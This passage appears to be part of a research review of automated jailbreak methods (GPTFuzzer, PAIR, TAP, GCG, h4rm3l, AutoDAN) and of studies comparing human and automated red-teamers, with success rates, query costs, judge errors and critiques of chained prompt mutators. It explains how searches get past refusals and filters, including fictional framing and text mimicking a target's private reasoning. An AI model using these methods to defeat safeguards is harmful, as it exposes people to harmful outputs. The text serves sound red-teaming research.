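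The pool soon contains both proven templates and barely tested ones, so the program needs a rule for choosing between them. A standard rule from other fuzzers gives each template the score

$$\bar r + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}},$$

where $\bar r$ is its average reward so far, $n$ is the number of times the program has chosen it and $N$ is the number of rounds. The second term favours neglected templates, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly. Yu and colleagues worried that this rule would keep returning to the descendants of one early success. Their own version arranges templates in a family tree, sometimes stops partway down a branch, and gives smaller rewards to long lines of descent.

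On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template found with the tree rule succeeded on 60% of questions, compared with 55% for the standard rule and 37% for random selection. Using only one mutator instead of all five lowered the best template's success rate to between 23% and 47%, depending on the mutator.

This search still depends heavily on the handwritten templates it starts from. Yu and colleagues tested GPTFuzzer on 46 questions for which every handwritten template had failed against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Starting from the five strongest templates, it succeeded on all 46, using about 22 queries on average. When it started only from templates that had never worked on that model, it succeeded on 21 and used about 359 queries on average.

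### An attacker model that revises its prompts

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses one language model to attack another. The attacker model proposes a prompt and the target answers it. If a judge decides that the answer is not a jailbreak, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the score, then writes a new version along with an assessment of what to improve. The target receives each prompt without the earlier ones. The loop ends at the first success or after a set number of tries, and several loops can run in parallel.

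PAIR runs without a person in the loop, but people wrote the attacker's instructions. Chao and colleagues prepared three sets, based on role-play, logical appeal and appeals to authority, each with examples. Of the 88 jailbreaks found on Vicuna, 82 came from the role-play instructions, so the family of attack PAIR finds depends heavily on what people suggested to it. Removing the examples lowered the success rate from 93% to 76%.

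Refinement may also contribute less to PAIR's success than it first appears. Chao and colleagues found that a loop was most likely to succeed on its first or second query, so they ran many short loops instead of a few long ones. In very long loops, the attacker got stuck repeating itself. Much of PAIR's success seems to come from making many different first attempts, which is closer to random sampling.

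Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR into a tree search called TAP. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes several revisions of each surviving prompt.
2. An evaluator model removes revisions that no longer ask for what the original request asked for.
3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
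4. If no prompt succeeded, TAP keeps the highest-scoring ones for the next round.

PAIR is the special case of TAP with one revision per round and no removals. Against GPT-4-Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without the off-topic check, it succeeded on 72% and averaged 55.4 queries. TAP keeps only a limited number of prompts after each round, so enough off-topic revisions can displace every on-topic prompt. Without branching, success fell to 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues repeated that version 40 times per request to compensate for its fewer queries.

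### Genetic search

A genetic search makes each generation of prompts from the best-scoring ones in the last, usually until a prompt succeeds or the budget runs out. *AutoDAN* (2023) uses a hierarchical version designed to keep prompts readable. The method takes less compute than gradient search but still takes some time, and it does poorly on Llama 2 with a robust system prompt. *AutoDAN* likens this to the vanishing gradient problem, in which a training signal becomes too weak to learn from. Presumably the candidates all score about equally badly, so selecting the best ones does little to improve the next generation.

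One remedy is a finer score. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) evolves a whole invented conversation, which it sends to the target in one call. A judge scores each response from 0 to 5, so the search can use partial successes that GPTFuzzer would have discarded. The search usually builds on the higher-scoring conversations, but gives every score group some chance so that it doesn't settle on one idea too early.

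Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used a trial run to choose among mutators that people had devised. They started with nine ways of framing the conversation, ranked them by how much each contributed, and kept five, because adding the other four brought no improvement and sometimes made the results worse.

### Gradient search for a suffix

Zou and colleagues call the method behind their optimised strings Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It searches for a suffix that makes the model's reply begin with a particular affirmative phrase restating the request. If $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input, including the suffix, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ is the desired opening of $H$ tokens, GCG changes the suffix to minimise

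$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}\right).$$

The loss is low when the model assigns that opening a high probability. Zou and colleagues chose this target over a complete harmful answer because a request has many acceptable answers, and a target written for one request would not produce a suffix that works on others. They included a restatement of the request in the opening because a bare word of agreement is too easy to obtain. A suffix could produce one if it contained an instruction to forget the request and do something harmless.

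Text is made of separate tokens, so the search can't adjust a suffix smoothly, and trying every possible replacement at every position would take too long. GCG therefore uses a gradient to estimate how much each possible token swap would lower the loss. It then tests a random sample of the promising swaps by measuring their exact loss, keeps the best one, and repeats for a set number of steps. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so GCG attacks on closed models have to rely on transfer.

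Zou and colleagues add up the losses over several requests and models to find a suffix that works widely. They start with one request and add another each time the suffix succeeds on all the current ones.

### Building new transformations from parts

The methods described so far search for prompts, templates or strings. In *H4RM3L*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) search for transformations instead. They built a small programming language, h4rm3l, whose basic operations each turn one piece of text into another, for example by translating it, encoding it or placing it in a role-play frame. A program chains several of these operations and can run on any request.

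In each of a fixed number of rounds, a helper model receives the available operations and a sample of existing programs, and proposes a batch of new ones. The system tries each valid program on five harmful requests, and a judge scores the responses. Programs that score above the pool's average join the pool and can serve as examples in later rounds. Doumbouya and colleagues found that the search did better when it chose examples based on their own success, or the success of programs generated from them, than when it chose at random.

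Scoring each program on only five requests keeps the search fast but makes the score rough. A program that works on 40% of requests has about a 9% chance of succeeding on at least four of the five. A search that tries thousands of programs will select many that were just lucky, so a tester needs to measure the winners again on other requests.

Human ideas still matter even here. Success rates fell significantly when Doumbouya and colleagues expressed every transformation through two generic operations instead of specialised ones defined by people.

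### Four types of search

The four search labels of Fang and colleagues differ in how one attempt affects the next. Single-pass construction has no loop, and in stochastic sampling the attempts are independent. Stateful selection carries the attacker's own records from one attempt to the next but does not use the target's responses. Only victim-in-the-loop optimisation uses those responses to revise the next prompt.

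They label PAIR and TAP as victim-in-the-loop. The table applies their definitions to the other methods.

| Method | Who or what devised it | What applies it | What selects | Search type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | People | A script | Nothing, or people picking the best | Single-pass |
| Mutators of Bugnot and colleagues | People | A language model | Nothing | Single-pass |
| Best-of-N | People, who chose the kinds of change | A script | The judge, by ending the search | Stochastic sampling |
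| GPTFuzzer | People wrote the seeds; a model writes variants | A script | A classifier and a selection rule | Victim-in-the-loop |
| PAIR | A model, following people's instructions | The same model | The judge, by ending the search | Victim-in-the-loop |
| TAP | A model, following people's instructions | The same model | An evaluator, before and after each query | Victim-in-the-loop |
| AutoDAN | People wrote the seeds; an algorithm evolves them | A genetic algorithm | A score for each candidate | Closest to victim-in-the-loop |
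| GCG | An algorithm | A script that adds the suffix | The probability of the chosen opening | Closest to victim-in-the-loop |
| h4rm3l | People wrote the operations; a model combines them | A program | The judge's score on five requests | Victim-in-the-loop |

None of these methods uses stateful selection. JailExpert, an example of stateful selection from *Jailbreak Foundry*, draws on experience from earlier attacks. GCG does not strictly belong in the scheme, because Fang and colleagues exclude white-box attacks.

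Best-of-N also uses the target's responses, but only to decide when to stop, whereas PAIR uses a failed response to revise the next prompt. An attack's type can also depend on the model being tested. A GCG string found by a long search on Vicuna and sent once to GPT-4 is single-pass in a test of GPT-4, because the search used no feedback from GPT-4.

### What each method needs and the traces it leaves

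The figures below come from different papers and target models, so they show rough scale only. The helper column leaves out judges.

| Method | Access needed | Reported queries to the target | Helper model | Human work | Typical traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Replies | One per template | None | Writing and choosing templates | Well-known phrases |
| Mutators of Bugnot and colleagues | Replies | One per rewrite | Rewriter | An instruction for each mutator | Possible drift from the request |
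| Best-of-N | Replies | Up to N | None | Choosing the kinds of change | Odd spelling and capitals |
| GPTFuzzer | Replies | 22 to 359 on average for the 46 resistant questions | Mutation model | 77 seeds and 7,700 labelled responses | Structures from the seeds; request unchanged |
| PAIR | Replies | 10 to 56 per success | Attacker | Three sets of instructions | Long but readable prompts |
| TAP | Replies | 12 to 116 per request | Attacker and evaluator | Instructions for both models | Readable prompts, with less drift |
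| GCG | Weights | About 256,000 per request | None | Choosing the desired opening | A suffix of gibberish |
| h4rm3l | Replies | Up to 100 per round | Proposer | A library of operations | Depends on the program |

The table omits AutoDAN because its resource requirements are harder to express in these terms. Mehrotra and colleagues list it among the attacks that need white-box access, so a method that produces readable prompts can't necessarily run against a closed model.

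Query counts are hard to compare because papers average them differently. Chao and colleagues average only over successful searches. On Llama-2, PAIR succeeded on 4 of 100 requests, using 56 queries per success. If each of the 96 failed searches used all 90 queries allowed, the whole run took nearly 8,900 queries, or about 2,200 per jailbreak. Mehrotra and colleagues report the mean number of queries per request, which better reflects the total number used. Neither figure includes calls to the attacker model or the judge.

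Some searches produce attacks that can work on many requests, such as GPTFuzzer templates, universal GCG suffixes and h4rm3l programs, while PAIR and TAP start again for every request. On the two most resistant targets, h4rm3l took more than 60 rounds, or roughly 6,000 queries, for its top 20 programs to average above 80% success, but applying those programs to new requests then takes little extra work.

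Queries also differ in the resources they require. An attacker makes GCG's 256,000 queries on a private copy of the model, where no provider can notice them, and the main requirement is hardware. Chao and colleagues measured 1.8 hours and 72 GB of graphics memory for GCG, compared with 34 seconds and under three cents for a successful PAIR attack on Vicuna. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) nevertheless describes PAIR as computationally demanding, because it stores the history of prompts and responses and so uses many tokens. PAIR needs much less computation than GCG but much more than a single rewrite.

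GPTFuzzer sends many queries directly to the target model, and Yu and colleagues warn that a provider may block an account that sends them too often. They also note that the harmful question stays unchanged inside the template, so a keyword filter could catch it.

Readable prompts are harder to filter, but filters can still block some of them. When Chao and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 56% to 3%, while PAIR's fell only from 88% to 81%. On GPT-3.5, however, PAIR's fell from 51% to 17%. The prompts were built against undefended models, so a search run with the filter in place might have found ways around it.

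Drift is harder to notice, because a drifted prompt can look normal. The target answers it, but the answer no longer addresses the original request. TAP checks for drift before each query. Best-of-N needs this check less, since small spelling changes usually leave the meaning recoverable.

### How the judge shapes what a search finds

A judge's mistake in a single-pass test gives one response the wrong mark, but in a search it can also change which prompts come next.

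Suppose a judge wrongly passes a failed response with probability $f$, and its errors are independent. The chance that it passes at least one of $K$ failures is

$$1-(1-f)^K.$$

GPTFuzzer's classifier had a false positive rate of 2.7% on its validation set. If errors were independent, that rate would give about a 50% chance of at least one false success over 25 failed attempts. Errors on similar responses are probably correlated, so the true figure could be lower, but a search that stops at the first apparent success will return any false positive it reaches. Vega and colleagues guard against this by counting a request as a success only if more than a certain share of the attempts pass. However, a high threshold will miss a request on which only one attempt truly worked.

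Judges can also miss successful jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority verdict of three human experts. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often but counted 16% of failed attempts as jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard, an open model that made this mistake on only 7% of failures but missed 47% of real jailbreaks. This is a cautious choice for reporting success rates. During the search, however, each miss makes PAIR revise a prompt that has already worked, so its query counts probably overstate how many queries an attacker with a better judge would need.

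A judge's errors spread further when a search builds on its successes. In PAIR, a false positive ends one search, but in GPTFuzzer or h4rm3l it adds a failed template or program to the pool, where it can serve as a model for new ones. This is a concern for h4rm3l because its judge agreed with the human consensus on 78% of responses, compared with 93% for individual human annotators. Of the responses the judge called harmful, 28% were not harmful according to the consensus.

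GCG avoids these errors during its search because it doesn't use a judge of harm. It instead maximises the probability of an affirmative opening, which is an imperfect substitute because the model may then decline or continue with something useless. Graded scores such as TAP's give a search more guidance than a yes or no, but they also reward any feature that the judge overvalues. If a judge overvalues detail, for example, the search will tend to favour prompts that produce long answers, whether or not the answers are correct.

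Using the same judge to guide the search and to measure the final success rate hides this problem, since the search has already selected for responses that the judge scores highly. Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-4 for both, but they also labelled responses themselves without knowing which attack had produced them, and found qualitatively similar results. Human labels on a sample of final responses are a reasonable minimum for any search that relies on an automated judge.

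## Whether automated methods beat handcrafted ones

The main direct comparisons of people and programs have had conflicting results. People did better in a 2024 test of defended models and in a 2025 competition, while programs did better in the records of a hacking site and in a 2026 test by OpenAI. In each comparison, the two sides also differed in something else, such as the number of attempts, turns or attackers.

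### Scripts and typing on a hacking site

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. Its 30 language-model challenges were security puzzles, which typically required the user to extract a secret string from a model's instructions or from a database that a chatbot could read. The site could check a success exactly, without a judge, but these successes are weak evidence about requests for harmful content.

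Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who only typed prompts by hand. However, the users chose their own method, and someone who writes a script is probably more skilled and committed than someone who types a few prompts. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, partly because Mulla and colleagues used the number of requests to help decide which sessions were automated.

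Of the 347 cases in the automated group, 187 mixed manual and automated sessions and had a 63.1% success rate, while the 160 purely automated cases reached 76.9%. Someone who failed by hand and then wrote a script therefore counts only in the automated group.

Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so differences in difficulty between challenges don't explain the result. However, some of those rates are based on one or two automated solutions, and comparing within a challenge doesn't control for differences between users.

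Successful manual attempts were often faster than automated ones, with median times of 1.5 and 11.6 minutes, according to Mulla and colleagues. They also call manual work 5.2 times faster, which doesn't match those medians. They point out that a user who can solve a puzzle in a few minutes has no reason to automate it, so the manual times come disproportionately from easy puzzles.

### Were the turns or the people responsible?

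In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had experienced red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, try 240 HarmBench requests against four defended models. The red-teamers worked for Scale AI. Each had up to 30 minutes per request, and a second or third person sometimes tried again from scratch. Reviewers and a GPT-4o classifier then checked the apparent successes.

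On the three open models, Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR and GPTFuzzer, and counted a request as a successful jailbreak if any of the six worked. The defences are named after their training methods.

| Defence | People | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |

The human attackers could hold a conversation, while every automated attack had to succeed in a single turn. Of the successful human jailbreaks, 91.62% took more than one turn. Counting only one-turn successes, people broke about 6% of the requests, averaged over all four defences. That figure is not a fair estimate of what people can do in one turn, because nobody asked them to succeed in one. Li and colleagues suggest restricting people to one turn as a future experiment. They left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn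 attack, because its code was not yet available.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) compared Crescendo with PAIR and TAP using the same query budget. Crescendo did worse overall but better on the more robust targets. So extra turns alone don't guarantee an advantage, but they may help against the kind of well-defended model that Scale AI tested.

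People can also beat a program without any conversation. In a competition described in the next part, contestants had to plant a single piece of text in data that an AI agent would read, and together they still did better than an automated search. The multiple turns and the human attackers probably both contributed to the Scale AI result, but we can't tell from the data how much each contributed.

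### One competition with three possible winners

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an online competition with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. The attacks were prompt injections, not requests for harmful content. On 29 scenarios, the paper compares the contestants with a genetic search that used a language model to write new candidate attacks.

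At least one person succeeded on every scenario, so people collectively scored 100%. The automated search scored 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them scored 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Whether people beat the search easily, narrowly or not at all therefore depends on which people it is compared with.

Nasr and colleagues explain in an appendix why such comparisons are hard. Contestants range from experts to beginners, and some submit the same thing repeatedly, so an average understates what a skilled attacker can do. Taking the best result from hundreds of people favors the humans, because the search had only one run per scenario. Its results varied a lot between runs, and they expect that several independent runs would have improved them considerably.

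Counting attempts also doesn't settle which kind of method is better, because a program can make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person and still finish sooner. People also spread their effort unevenly, while the automated search had the same limit everywhere.

The competition's success rates are also hard to interpret because contestants earned more points for shorter prompts. Many presumably kept submitting after their first success to find a shorter version. On one undefended scenario, only 0.2% of submissions against GPT-5 mini worked, but that figure partly reflects how often people tried prompts that were too short.

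### Reused prompts and newly written ones

Chu and colleagues ran 17 attacks on nine models. The best was LAA, an automated search that starts from a handwritten prompt, with an average success rate of 87%. The handwritten prompt AIM averaged 62% but failed completely on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

Adding defences changed the ranking. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier that screens prompts, cut the success rates of LAA and AIM to zero but left TAP's at 59%. With all eight defences running, every attack built on handwritten seeds scored about zero, whether or not a search had improved the seed. Among the attacks without such seeds, PAIR still succeeded 16% of the time, TAP 19% and DrAttack 36%. DrAttack splits up a request and substitutes harmless-looking synonyms.

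These defences were tested against attacks that were not adapted to them. When Nasr and colleagues gave their search the filter's verdicts as feedback, the prompt injections it produced succeeded 94% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by a later version of the same filter.

Handwritten seeds can still be useful when no filter is set up to detect them. *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, 2026) compared three automated attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. GPTFuzzer, which starts from 25 handwritten templates, succeeded on 15 of 18 requests for $0.47 in fees. PAPILLON, a similar fuzzer that starts with no templates, succeeded on 4 for $2.70. AttnGCG, a variant of GCG, succeeded on one. Excluding the hardware that ran the target, each success cost about 3 cents with GPTFuzzer and 68 cents with PAPILLON.

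PAPILLON cost more because it writes a separate template for each request, whereas GPTFuzzer tries each template on all 18. Martignago and colleagues attribute GPTFuzzer's higher success rate to its human-written seeds. This is plausible, but they didn't test the seeds without mutation, and 18 requests are too few for a firm ranking. The marking also favoured GPTFuzzer, because for each request the final judge checked GPTFuzzer's apparent successes until it confirmed one, but checked only PAPILLON's best-scoring response.

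The 83% depends heavily on how the test was run. Chu and colleagues measured 25% for GPTFuzzer on the same model, but they used different questions, allowed at most 50 changes to the prompt and took a single response from the target. Martignago and colleagues allowed 500 rounds and counted a success in any of them.

### How strong the attacker is

Panfilov and colleagues studied how much an attack depends on the attacker's ability. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, using four automated attacks that imitate human tactics. They first removed the attackers' safety training, so that a refusal to take part would not look like a lack of skill. For each pair, they took the best attack and allowed up to 25 attempts per request.

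More capable attackers did better, and success fell sharply once the target became more capable than the attacker. To measure capability, they used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If $a$ and $t$ are the scores of the attacker and target as fractions, their typical trend is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR})=1.73\,[\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)]-0.79,$$

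where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Equal scores give a success rate of about 31%. If the attacker scores 0.898 and the target 0.95, the rate drops to about 11%.

Panfilov and colleagues chose a test score of 0.898 to represent a human red-teamer, and predict that people will become less effective as models improve. However, no people took part in the study, and a test score is a doubtful measure of a person's skill at jailbreaking. The researchers acknowledge that people carry what they learn from one request to the next, which the four attacks don't do. Safety training also matters, since four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their test scores would suggest.

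A model's general capability is also an imperfect guide to how well it attacks. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), the small Phi-3.5-mini succeeded 10% to 13% of the time, while the much larger Qwen2-72B managed about 7%. Those attacks targeted the faithfulness of answers, not refusals. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes jailbreak attackers with only a billion parameters that broke much larger models after specialised training. Panfilov and colleagues say their trend may miss gains from such training.

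### Models that plan their own attacks

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can plan a jailbreak conversation without a purpose-built search. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four of them general instructions and had each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models about 70 harmful requests. The headline success rate of 97.14% is the share of requests (68 of 70) that drew the most harmful grade of answer in at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairings.

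Success rates varied widely across attackers and targets. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 jailbroke at least one target on 90% of requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on only 12.86%. Qwen3 often included its plan in its messages to the target, and sometimes mistakenly began defending the target. The four attackers together jailbroke Claude 4 Sonnet on 2 of the 70 requests and DeepSeek-V3 on 63.

When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly, no target gave the most harmful grade of answer more than 4.28% of the time, so the conversations clearly made such answers more common. The study had no human attackers for comparison, so it can't show that the attacking models were better than people. These models mostly used tactics suggested in their instructions and invented few of their own.

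The most direct evidence that a program can beat people at writing attacks came in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an OpenAI model to attack while other models trained to resist it. They then took scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest and had models replace the text human contestants had written, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, with no special training and no access to the target, roughly matched the people with a single attack per scenario. It did better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red did better still and succeeded in far more scenarios than the people.

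The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but it had trained against earlier OpenAI models, which may have included this target. The comparison also uses average success rates, which can hide how well the best contestants did. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

GPT-Red found at least one kind of attack that was new to its developers. It wrote text resembling the target's private reasoning, which the target then treated as its own. Another group discovered the same trick at about the same time. GPT-Red's discovery weakens the argument that automated methods don't find new strategies. That argument seemed stronger in 2025, when Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among their search's results.

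Other recent programs also automate work that people used to do. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) lets an agent rewrite the attack program itself instead of only the prompts. On models that the agent had not used during development, this raised success by an average of 17 percentage points over the best existing automated method. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) reports 63.2% success when the target diagnoses why an attack failed and a separate attacker writes the next one. Without the target's reasoning, success fell by 6% to 17%, so part of the program's advantage comes from information that an outside attacker often can't see.

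### What people and programs cost

Successful human jailbreaks in the Scale AI test took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. These averages exclude failures. On RR, people succeeded on 124 requests, taking 13.9 minutes each on average, and failed on 116. If each failure took a full 30-minute session, the average rises to about 42 minutes per success, not counting reviewers' time. Li and colleagues describe human testing as orders of magnitude more expensive than automated attacks.

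GPTFuzzer's cost of a few cents per success excludes the human work of writing its templates. GPT-Red was far more expensive to develop, using roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent OpenAI production model. That expense makes sense for a company that will use GPT-Red to attack many models, but probably not for someone who needs to test one chatbot once. For a single test, a few skilled people might be cheaper than building a new attacker, though an existing program would usually be cheaper than either.

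The best argument for automated methods is that they can repeat the same large test on every new model and keep trying after many failures. One scripted session on Crucible failed 613 times before it succeeded. Automated methods also improve as the models that run them improve, and GPT-Red suggests that the best ones now match or exceed typical human contestants on at least some tasks.

People have been better than automated methods at coming up with ideas for attacks. Panfilov and colleagues note that several tactics that work across many models, including multi-turn attacks and past-tense wording, came from people and don't arise naturally in automated searches. A large group of people will also think about the problem in many different ways, while a search can end up trying only variations of one idea. A tester who relies only on automated methods may therefore miss a weakness that one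 person with an unusual approach would find.

### What a fair trial would hold equal

A fair trial would test people and programs on the same harmful requests, targets and filters, with the same feedback and information about the defences. The same judge would score both, without knowing which side had produced a response. To separate the effect of using a person or a program from the effect of the number of turns, the trial would need four groups, with some people and some programs limited to one turn and others allowed many.

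The organisers would assign people to groups at random, since volunteers who choose automation differ from those who don't. They would recruit people of known skill levels and report each person's results as well as the group's. If the report uses the best result from 20 people, it should compare that with the best of 20 independent runs of the program, or else compare one typical person with one typical run.

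Comparing people and programs over equal numbers of attempts would be unfair to one or the other, because people write slowly and programs depend on volume. It would be better to plot success against both money and time, counting failed attempts and reporting the cost of developing the method separately. A further group of people free to use any program would work most like a serious attacker. On Crucible, users who mixed manual and automated methods did worse than those who used only automation, but they had chosen their own methods, and some may have turned to automation only after failing a challenge by hand.

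## Testing whether combined transformations add anything

The jailbreak prompts that people write usually combine several tactics. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in 16,854 harmful prompts from public chat logs and found about six per prompt. To find out whether combining tactics helps, a tester has to measure the success rate of each tactic alone as well as that of the combination.

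Bugnot and colleagues tested this for their twelve mutators by applying every ordered pair of different mutators (12 × 11 = 132 pairs) to the 520 AdvBench requests and sending the results to gpt-3.5-turbo, gpt-4-turbo and deepseek-chat. All three models were already old when the paper appeared in May 2026, so the rates below are weak evidence about current models. They chose these models deliberately, because if a model blocks every weak attack, all the pairs score zero and no interaction can be measured.

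### The twelve mutators alone

Before chaining anything, Bugnot and colleagues ran each mutator by itself on all 520 requests. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Mutator | gpt-3.5-turbo | gpt-4-turbo | deepseek-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenario | 69.9 | 46.6 | 63.1 |
| Translation | 24.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Worked examples (n-shot) | 19.2 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| Encryption | 17.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
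| Forced completion | 15.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Cognitive hacking | 12.2 | 13.9 | 14.4 |
| Gaslighting | 9.1 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Privilege escalation | 5.5 | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Role-play | 3.0 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Prompt injection | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Obfuscation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Average of all twelve | 14.8 | 7.0 | 11.9 |
| Average without fictional scenario | 9.8 | 3.4 | 7.3 |

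Fictional framing accounts for much of the average success rate. Without it, the average for gpt-4-turbo falls by about half, from 7.0% to 3.4%, so a tester who left out this one mutator could report a much safer model. The ranking of the other mutators also changes between models, with translation second on gpt-3.5-turbo and eighth on deepseek-chat.

### Two tests for a pair

The first mutator rewrites the request, and the second rewrites the first one's output. Bugnot and colleagues call this chaining method naive because it doesn't check whether the intermediate prompt is good or pick a better order for the mutators.

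A pair then has to pass two tests. The first is completeness, which requires both transformations to still be present in the final prompt. If the second rewrite has erased the first, the combination amounts to a single mutator. For each mutator, Bugnot and colleagues set up a language model as a classifier that detects traces of it, and a prompt is complete only if the classifiers for both mutators detect them.

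They call the second test validity, which here has nothing to do with the quality of the model's answer. It asks whether the pair beats each of its parts. If $C_{ab}$ is the set of requests for which the chain of $a$ followed by $b$ is complete, the pair passes on a given target model when

$$\mathrm{ASR}(a \to b \mid C_{ab}) > \max\big(\mathrm{ASR}(a),\ \mathrm{ASR}(b)\big).$$

When gaslighting is followed by worked examples, for instance, the gaslighting mutator adds a false claim to the prompt, and the n-shot mutator then puts invented exchanges around the result. One classifier checks that the false claim is still there, and another checks for the examples. Prompts that fail either check are excluded.

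On deepseek-chat, gaslighting alone scores 16.3% and worked examples alone score 7.7%, so the pair has to beat 16.3%. If 400 of the 520 prompts were complete, for example, it would need at least 66 successes. The score to beat is 19.2% on gpt-3.5-turbo, from worked examples, and 9.8% on gpt-4-turbo, from gaslighting. The pair beat the higher individual score on deepseek-chat and gpt-3.5-turbo but did not on gpt-4-turbo.

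### Which pairs passed

Depending on the model, roughly 7 to 18 of the 132 pairs (5% to 14%) passed both tests. No pair outperformed its parts on all three models.

Many combinations failed because one transformation destroyed the other. When obfuscation came first, most pairs produced no prompts that kept both transformations. Presumably the model applying the second transformation replaced the odd characters with normal text, as language models tend to do. Encryption followed by paraphrasing also failed, unsurprisingly, since it is hard to paraphrase encrypted text and keep it encrypted. Transformations that changed the meaning survived more often. Pairs that included gaslighting kept both transformations in about 420 of 520 prompts on average.

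However, chains that combined prompt injection with obfuscation, translation, encryption or paraphrasing rarely succeeded even when complete. They were complete in about 338 cases on average and succeeded in only 0.76% of them.

Order mattered even when both changes remained in the prompt. Gaslighting, cognitive hacking, privilege escalation and translation all scored higher when a fictional scenario followed them. But these chains still did worse than the fictional scenario alone, so the gain came from the scenario, and the first mutator made it less effective. Putting the fictional scenario first generally lowered its success rate too.

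The paper is not entirely consistent about which pairs help. One table marks gaslighting followed by fiction as a gain on all three models, which would contradict the finding that no pair helps on every model, but according to the text the gain is only over gaslighting by itself. The discussion also names fiction followed by gaslighting as synergistic, although the results give little support for that. It is safer to rely on the formal test, which fictional framing mostly fails.

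### How far to trust the 5% to 14%

A pair's success rate covers only the requests for which both changes survived, while the rates for single mutators cover all 520, so the comparison can be biased. Suppose gaslighting alone works on 16% of all requests but on 25% of the 134 for which a particular chain is complete. If the chain works on 20% of those 134, it will pass the comparison because 20% is above 16%, even though adding the second mutator lowered the success rate on those requests. The comparison could also understate a chain's benefit if the complete prompts involve harder requests.

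A related problem is that Bugnot and colleagues checked survival only in the chains, so a single mutator's rate includes any prompts that it failed to transform properly. This probably favours the pairs. Computing all three rates on the same requests and applying the same check to each would fix both problems. For someone who only wants to know whether a chain is worth running, the better rate counts all 520 requests, including those for which the second rewrite erased the first.

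Small samples are another worry. To avoid judging pairs on a handful of prompts, Bugnot and colleagues dropped every pair whose number of complete prompts fell below the median for that model, which was 134 for deepseek-chat. With 134 prompts and a success rate near 10%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{134}} \approx 0.026,$$

or 2.6 percentage points. The single rate has its own error of about 1.3 points, so a gap of two or three points between a pair and its stronger part could easily be noise. The test has no margin for this. A pair exactly as effective as its stronger part would pass about half the time by luck.

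Since the filter leaves about 66 pairs per model, some of the passes are probably luck of this kind. Luck would also help explain why no pair passed on all three models. If one pair in ten passed on each model and the passes were unrelated, we would expect only about 0.13 pairs (132 × 0.1³) to pass on all three. Bugnot and colleagues may be right to conclude that the gains depend on how each model was aligned, but luck would produce much the same pattern.

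I would not put everything down to chance, however, if the same combination kept turning up, and to some extent it does.

Gaslighting, cognitive hacking and translation each passed on both deepseek-chat and gpt-3.5-turbo when followed by worked examples. These three pairs share a mutator, so they are not independent evidence, but they are the best candidates for a real effect. Rerunning them with fresh rewrites and new requests would be an easy way to check.

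The median filter removes about half the pairs whatever the data look like, so it would by itself produce the result Bugnot and colleagues report, that roughly half of all pairs failed to preserve both transformations. No more than about half of the 132 pairs could have passed. Among the eligible pairs, the success rate is 10% to 28%.

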